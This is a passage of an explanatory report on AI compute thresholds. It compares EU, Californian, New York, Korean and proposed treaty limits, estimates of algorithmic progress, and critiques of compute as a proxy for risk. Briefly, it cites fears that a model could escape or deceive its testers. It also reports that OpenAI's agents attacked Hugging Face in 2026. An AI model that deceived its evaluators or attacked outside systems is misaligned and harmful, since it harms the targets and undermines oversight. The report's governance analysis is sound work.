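| Low-precision operations | Count the same as others | Not mentioned |

By the Commission's reasoning, the compute spent on an abandoned run counts toward the next model's total if the next run starts from the abandoned model's parameters, but not if only the lessons carry over. Under a compute cap, the authority would also have to treat the abandoned run as a possible violation, because a developer who trains past the limit and then deletes the model has still exceeded it.

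A cumulative total is also harder to know in advance. The Commission expects developers to estimate it before the main run starts and track it throughout the model's life. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. SB 53 also covers developers that have started training and intend to pass its threshold.

California will review its definitions every year from 2027. Its Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of pre-training alone would do well on all three, but it would miss more of what makes recent models capable than a broader count would.

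MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training after the main run, instead of counting all training toward a single total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which four specify compute thresholds and only MIRI's sets a number for this later training. A separate limit is useful when models above the cap on the main run already exist. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times that cap, so nobody could legally fine-tune it under a single total. A separate limit would allow a hospital, for example, to adapt it to read medical notes. However, inspectors would have to prevent people from splitting one large modification into many small ones.

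### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main run begins as work on the same model, so the model's training-compute total keeps growing. If another company modifies the model, the Commission's rule of thumb is that the company takes on a developer's legal duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

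For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company would have to train the model on roughly another 5 trillion tokens to use that much. Most modifications are far smaller, and the Commission acknowledges that few currently meet the test.

The limit is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That is only about a quarter of the usual limit for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a company may benefit from knowing how much compute its supplier used.

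A company that passes the limit by modifying a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks of the new version. For other models, its duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

The one-third rule is a sensible way to divide paperwork between companies, but it would be a poor basis for a red line. Because it measures a company's further training relative to the original model, it would allow an enormous amount of further training on the largest models. A compute cap would need to limit the total compute used to train a model, whoever did the training.

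### Gaps in the rules and how to close them

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) is the most detailed study of what a simple count leaves out. It examines the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and suggests changes to address four techniques.

The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding fine-tuning compute to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They did not want to count all fine-tuning because people publish too many fine-tuned models for regulators to track. Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

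They derived the 15% from earlier experiments on how a model's error falls as compute increases. The results varied by about 1% by chance, so they looked for the extra compute that would reduce the error by 2%, enough to be fairly sure of a real improvement. In those experiments, error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

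This is an increase of 14.4% before rounding up. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is 17% of the pre-training compute, so it counts, and the total of 1.05 × 10^26 exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

The calculation finds the smallest improvement one could reliably detect, which may have little to do with danger. It also treats fine-tuning as if it were more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the original compute, too little for their rule to count. The rule is a reasonable way to catch retraining labeled as fine-tuning, but it would miss a small, well-chosen change that makes a model much better at one dangerous task.

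The second gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators use "adjusted compute", the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. They would allow for up to about a tenfold saving, so a student that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train might count as 2 × 10^25.

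Ten is an upper estimate, though. In one set of experiments they cite, the best students used 60% less compute than ordinarily trained models with the same performance, which implies a multiplier of 2.5. A flat multiplier of ten would put many harmless models over the line, while a separate multiplier for each model would require tests after training. A regulator could instead add the teacher's entire training compute to the student's total. This would be easy to define, but even a tiny student would count as a giant model if its teacher was one. The Commission decided to leave out the teacher's training, which avoids that result but understates the compute that went into the student.

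The third technique is expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20–76% of the compute. To adjust for the saving, a regulator would multiply the measured compute by between 1.25 and about 4.2. Again, the range is too wide for one fixed correction to be fair to everyone.

Lastly, they recommend taking inference compute into account, because a model can sometimes give better answers by doing more computation. This is the hardest of their proposals to fit into a count of training compute. A developer can total the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data before release, but the amount of inference compute depends on what users ask for and how much they will pay. A rule could assess every model at a standard amount of inference compute, though that amount would be an assumption about use rather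 than a measurement of training. It could instead limit how much computation a model may do for one task, which would require monitoring after release.

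## Which compute thresholds exist or have been proposed, and how were the numbers chosen?

The laws described here set only trigger thresholds, and none of them forbids a training run, however large. Compute caps exist only in proposals from researchers and campaigners.

The table below compares the main thresholds. Besides the European, Californian and federal rules, it covers New York's RAISE Act, South Korea's AI Framework Act and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute.

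| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, from the Commission's guidelines | In force | The developer documents the model and adopts a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model, reduces its risks, reports serious incidents and guards against theft |
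| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The developer had to tell the government about training, security and test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
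| South Korea's AI Framework Act | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | The developer assesses and manages risks |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Proposal, 2023 | Regulation above the lower figure, a ban above the higher |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Proposal, 2025 | Approval and monitoring above the lower figure, a ban above the higher |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eight of the best chips of 2024 | Proposal, 2025 | Nobody may own more without international monitoring |
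| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | Proposal, 2025 | A ban |

The thresholds set in total FLOP range from 10^21 to 10^27, a factor of a million. Aguirre's proposed ban starts well above the legal thresholds, but the bans proposed by Miotti and MIRI start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties.

### Duties above the legal thresholds

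According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a specialised model for weather forecasting or transcription does not count as general-purpose under the EU's rules, even if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is the EU's lower threshold.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same category based on factors such as its training data or number of users.

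The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report training runs above its threshold, including planned ones. It also set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or more than 6,000 times the largest cluster that MIRI would allow outside monitored sites.

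California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. Newsom himself objected partly to the threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

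SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the audits. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener's office presented the bill as a transparency rule based on recommendations from the governor's expert group.

Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on its model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

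According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. But the law uses compute, not the likelihood of such harm, to select the models it covers.

A federal executive order in December 2025 sought to discourage state AI laws such as SB 53. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California was still working out how to implement the law that November, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI rules around the world.

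New York's law has become more like California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing, though not from training, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

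Numerical thresholds are still unusual elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China. Seventeen of the 20 define general-purpose AI or something close to it, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description of the model or of the content it produces.

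Schwab and colleagues also chose their sample so that, according to published estimates, no developer based in South Korea had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. South Korea's threshold therefore applied only to foreign companies at that point.

### How lawmakers chose their numbers

Lawmakers mostly chose their thresholds by looking at which models existed. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 FLOP would cover the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act also defines the capabilities of concern relative to existing models, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.

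The US order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, above every known model. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 operations, and outsiders estimated that a few others had also passed that level. No developer had officially reported passing 10^26.

They divided the possible thresholds at that time into three ranges:

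- **10^26 to 10^27 operations, above the best existing models.** A threshold here focuses on the models most likely to have unfamiliar abilities, but may miss a dangerous one.
- **10^25 to 10^26, level with the best models.** The authority can check whether companies are right that their current models are safe.
- **10^24 to 10^25, below the best models.** This leaves a wide safety margin, but has the greatest chance of burdening developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

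The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold difference between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 amounted to only about 20 months of growth.

None of these numbers came from calculating how much compute makes a model dangerous. In an online discussion of MIRI's proposal, one reader suspected that lawmakers had based their thresholds on what was politically feasible rather than on an analysis of safety. A MIRI researcher agreed, and therefore hoped that regulators would find MIRI's reasoning useful.

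This criticism is fair, but it matters less for a trigger threshold than for a cap. A reporting duty needs to cover the developers worth watching without producing more reports than the authority can handle. Compute is useful here because it tracks how much a developer can afford. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, so a company training at the higher level can also afford to report on it.

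The executive order's lower threshold for biology is harder to defend. Specialised biological tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more laboratories could exceed any threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler add that data quality matters much more for these tools, and that there is less evidence that training compute predicts what the tools can do. They were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology at all.

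### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* makes the most developed argument for using compute only as a trigger. More training compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks. Each link is imperfect. Some abilities appear to jump as the error falls gradually, and the risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can respond.

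Compute can be a poor proxy for risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in each were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk. The 0.8 is invented for illustration, since nobody has measured these correlations.

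Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the measure, the less costly and less final its consequences should be. They would use it in stages:

1. Compute identifies the few models that could plausibly pose large-scale risks and filters out the rest.
2. The developer notifies the authority, tests the model and takes some precautions, such as protecting it from theft.
3. The test results determine which safeguards the model needs. If it proves harmless, the developer can drop the precautions.

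Other fields use filters similar to compute thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. That number is a way to select platforms that deserve a closer look, not an estimate of the size at which a platform becomes dangerous.

A compute threshold would miss some problems. A small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one, so most AI rules should not depend on compute.

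Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that they affect fewer developers. MIRI's cap does the reverse by placing a ban, the strictest possible requirement, at the bottom of the range that Heim and Koessler call very cautious even for a reporting duty.

The disagreement is only partly about whether compute is a good proxy, since MIRI also treats it as imperfect. A rule that uses compute as a filter and then tests the models requires developers to build them first. Anyone who shares MIRI's fear that a system could escape or deceive its testers would think the rule has already failed once a model reaches the tests.

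### The proposed caps

Miotti's draft treaty introduced the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 but did not derive the number. Its lower threshold is 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass in 29 days. The draft's safety duties would therefore affect many university laboratories.

The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a company that trains with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers could argue that its operations don't count. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closes this gap by counting the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would presumably count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the cap.

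For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, that treaty requires a developer to submit its training code and a compute estimate before starting, and to give inspectors supervised access to its data. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft keeps the same thresholds, but its May 2026 *Summary* says that both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run.

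*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, bases its limit on chips because even a small cluster can train a large model if it runs for long enough. At the speed MIRI assumes, eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, also relied on compute limits in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The proposal would set them at several levels and enforce them through licences and an international treaty.

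Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It was above the largest training runs known when he published it, so it would have allowed the models people already used while stopping developers from going much further. He also proposed limiting the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, because a model that is safe at ordinary speed might be dangerous if it could do years of human work in a day. This limit is generous by everyday standards, since a model with 400 billion parameters could produce about 125 million tokens a second before reaching it.

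### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

MIRI has explained its numbers in more detail than anyone else. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, so it accepts that a cap could be too low as well as too high. Choosing the cap is difficult because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself.

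MIRI gives two reasons why scaling laws don't help much in estimating this. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the error of a larger one. First, predicting a model's error doesn't tell researchers what the model will be able to do. Benchmarks don't solve this problem, because a model that scores well may not have the same ability in real use. Second, the formula assumes that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

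MIRI did not consider the best models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought a dangerous model might not be far beyond them. It saw signs of this in the companies' own doubts about biological weapons and in OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher. It therefore wanted the cap set below existing models.

It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a good comparison if little is lost by stopping. A driver taking someone to hospital might reasonably slow down instead, and people who expect AI to produce new medicines think their situation is more like that.

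The proposed threshold is lower still because an agreement takes time to adopt. MIRI assumed that the agreement would come into force one to two years after the proposal, and that training efficiency would triple each year. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at that time would then be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. On MIRI's assumptions, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow new models about as capable as those two, even though it is below the compute used to train them. Faster progress would allow more capable models under the same cap.

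The gap between MIRI's two thresholds is also meant to leave a margin for secretly improved methods. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods from before the agreement, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so someone who secretly discovered a better method could use it there. The new method would have to be 100 times as efficient to match what a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve with the old ones. At a threefold gain each year, that would take just over four years of progress. MIRI calls it a gamble that neither 10^24 FLOP with old methods nor 10^22 FLOP with secretly improved ones is enough for a superintelligence.

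The lower threshold also has to be high enough not to restrict ordinary computer users. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so a home computer would have to train a model continuously for roughly one to three years to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Higher thresholds would be easier for inspectors to enforce, because larger clusters are much easier to find. At the speed MIRI assumes, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, and a cluster of 1,000 could complete one of 10^24 in the same time. MIRI recognized this advantage but decided not to give it much weight. In the discussion of the proposal, one reader thought it possible that someone could train a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which would take 27 hours on a single H100. No authority could enforce a cap that low,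 so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one.

Another way to set the threshold is to work backwards from a target breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan might leave too little breakout time because it allows chips and chip factories to remain.

The level of a cap also depends on its purpose. Someone mainly worried about unemployment might want to prevent any improvement on existing models, since even slightly better ones could replace more workers. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes would take considerably more compute than today's best models. It recommends staying below the compute used for those models only because it cannot say how much more superintelligence would take.

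### Weighing a cap that is too low against one that is too high

A small example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose governments have to choose between a cap of 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^26, and everyone will obey whichever they choose. All the numbers are invented:

- There is a 5% chance that models become capable of causing a permanent catastrophe below 10^24 FLOP, a 10% chance that this happens between 10^24 and 10^26, and an 85% chance that it takes more.
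- If the cap allows such a model, there is a 10% chance that somebody trains one and that tests and safeguards fail to prevent the catastrophe.
- The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A 10% chance of it is an expected loss of 100.
- The lower cap costs 1 unit in lost benefits, wherever the danger begins.

| Where the danger begins | Probability | Expected loss with a cap of 10^24 | Expected loss with a cap of 10^26 |
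|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | 5% | 101 | 100 |
| Between 10^24 and 10^26 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Above 10^26 | 85% | 1 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 6 | 15 |

The lower cap is better here, even though it is 85% likely to be unnecessary, because a cap that is too high causes 100 times as much loss as one that is too low.

To see what drives the result, let w be the probability that the danger begins between the two caps, f the probability that a dangerous model gets trained and the safeguards fail, L the loss from the catastrophe and B the benefits that the lower cap gives up. The first row of the table makes no difference to the choice, because neither cap prevents that catastrophe. The lower cap is better if

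w × f × L > B

This is the earlier test for a precursor limit, with the probability split into two parts. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Expected loss avoided by the lower cap | Benefits given up | Better cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10^24 |
| w is 2% instead of 10% | 2 | 1 | 10^24 |
| f is 0.1% instead of 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 10^26 |
| L is 50 instead of 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 10^26 |
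| B is 20 instead of 1 | 10 | 20 | 10^26 |

MIRI's central point, that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, is about w, the probability that the danger begins between the two caps. But w matters less than one might expect, because the comparison also depends on f. If f is 0.1%, the lower cap cannot be better even if w is 100%. If f is 50%, the lower cap is better whenever w exceeds 0.2%.

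MIRI believes that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, which implies a very high f. People who prefer to rely on tests and safeguards assume a much lower f. A larger L can make up for a small f. If the loss is a million units, the lower cap is better even when f is 0.1%. The answer therefore depends mostly on what would happen after somebody trained a dangerous model, and much less on how much compute the training would take. There is less evidence for the value of f than for any of the other numbers.

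There is some evidence about w. By 2025, outside estimates suggested that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. None of them had caused a permanent catastrophe, so it is unlikely that the danger began below 10^25 FLOP with the methods those developers used. Most of the 10% in the example would therefore have to come from better methods, which could make a model trained with the same compute much more capable.

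## How long does a fixed compute threshold keep its meaning?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models every year even if everyone obeyed it. How soon the cap stopped being useful would depend on the rate of this algorithmic progress. The main estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

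### How researchers estimate the rate

Developers change their methods, their data and the size of their training runs at the same time, so researchers have to estimate algorithmic progress by separating these effects statistically.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from standard collections. They started from a known scaling law:

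L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. Their best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

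Other estimates are fairly close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with another study's result of about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale and finds somewhat faster progress than earlier work did.

A MIRI researcher estimated much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using models from 2023 to 2025. The researcher took several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, found the least compute that had reached each score by each date, and fitted a line for each score. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The researcher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure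 would be between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal article by a co-author of the earlier studies, gives a best guess of 10 for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, which excludes reinforcement learning and other later improvements. The MIRI researcher included these improvements and measured how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, since followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

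The higher figures also depend on very few models. In the MIRI analysis, the compute needed fell 2.1-fold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold a year at another. Leaving out two models that may have used compute inefficiently lowered the average yearly reduction from 57-fold to 44-fold, though the median stayed at 16-fold.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. Many of them also do more computation before answering, which lowers the training compute they need without making them cheaper to use. But he agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for developers catching up with an existing model. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 they would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to match a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 a year earlier, a 13-fold fall in training compute. The index's publisher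 has since revised it, so nobody can check this prediction directly against current scores.

The lower figures have problems too. Epoch AI's article acknowledges that one of its author's papers relied on the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. The error bars on the estimates the article collects run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

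There is also evidence that the rate depends on how much compute developers use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern model, undid individual improvements and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. The combined gain from all the improvements they tested was 7.9-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

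Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This finding matters for a cap because much of what looked like steady invention may have come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point, that the gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. A cap would stop that growth, so the cap's effect might weaken more slowly than past trends suggest.

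I would not rely heavily on this, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the results for large training runs are extrapolations. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks are responsible for most of the progress.

### What a cap would allow after two years

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth C × r^t operations with today's methods. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

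| Yearly factor | What a run at the cap is worth after two years | Time for the cap to weaken tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 months |
| 10 | 10^26 FLOP | 12 months |
| 20 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 months |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 7 months |

After two years at the slowest of these rates, the largest legal run would have slightly less effective compute than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At a rate of 6, near the fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval, it would have about as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At a rate of 60, it would exceed the level at which Aguirre's much looser ban begins.

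The last figure is probably too high for a worldwide cap, because nobody could train a larger model for others to learn from and catch up with. Developers might quickly match the best models that existed when the cap began, then slow down. If only some countries joined, developers elsewhere would keep supplying new models to copy.

MIRI's plan also assumes that secret improvements would take about four years to close the hundredfold gap between its two thresholds. They would take two years if the yearly gain were tenfold, and just over one year if it were sixtyfold.

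Trigger thresholds weaken too. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold a year since then, a developer in October 2026 could match a model at that threshold with about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it has fallen tenfold a year, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough, below even the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

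### More computation for each answer

Developers can also improve a model's answers without training it further, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for what this is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

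Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does 10,000 times its usual computation on a task, an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The studies behind the rule support values from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

The gain depends on the task, and Ord expects it to be greatest where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. Finding a way to break into a computer is often such a task, since the attack either works or fails. Many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of computation, although OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

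Even the small clusters that MIRI would leave unmonitored could do this for a few tasks. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a thousand tokens, so 10,000 attempts at a thousand-token answer take 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish in about two minutes and could handle about 750 such tasks a day. Chips are usually less efficient than this when generating text, but a limit on chips still mostly restricts how many hard problems someone can work on, rather than whether they can work on one.

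Ord points out that needing more computation for each task also has a safety benefit. A model that needs 100 times the computation for each task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips, so its arrival would change the world less abruptly. A stolen copy would also be less useful, because the thief would have to pay for all that computation.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Extra inference can also improve the next model. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repeating two steps. First, it used its current model to search through thousands of possible moves, which produced better choices than the model made without searching. Then it trained the model to predict the results of the search, so the next search started with a better model. Ord suggests that developers might do something similar with language models, perhaps leading to very rapid progress.

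A compute cap would limit this only if it counted the computation used to generate the training material.

Distillation lets a developer start from somebody else's larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The saving was this large only because somebody else had already trained the teacher. Under a cap, openly released models above the limit could still serve as teachers, though developers could not lawfully train better ones.

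OpenAI's models show that capability can rise while training compute falls. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute, even though it was more capable. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more emphasis on training after the main run, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning. A compute cap that blocked GPT-4.5 could therefore have allowed GPT-5, unless OpenAI needed GPT-4.5 to help train GPT-5.

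This is an outside estimate for one pair of models, but it fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI writes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. The pattern is hard to measure because outsiders often don't know how much compute developers used to train the leading models.

### Hooker's critique, two years later

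Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called them, as implemented at the time, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reasons were that small models increasingly beat large ones, that training compute leaves out later improvements, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

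Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because she compares models by parameters rather than compute. She notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, only about five times as much. BLOOM, another of her examples, has 176 billion parameters but took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B.

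Her conclusion has held up better than these examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and, according to Epoch AI, scores substantially higher on a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-5 supports her point about improvements outside pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, predicted that such improvements would continue but would not let models skip whole generations of compute growth.

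She was less accurate in warning that thresholds might become "decorative" because so few models reached them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 will exceed the US executive order's 10^26. If this is right, regulators will have too many models to examine.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended the thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but it probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a trigger threshold at that level would have covered it.

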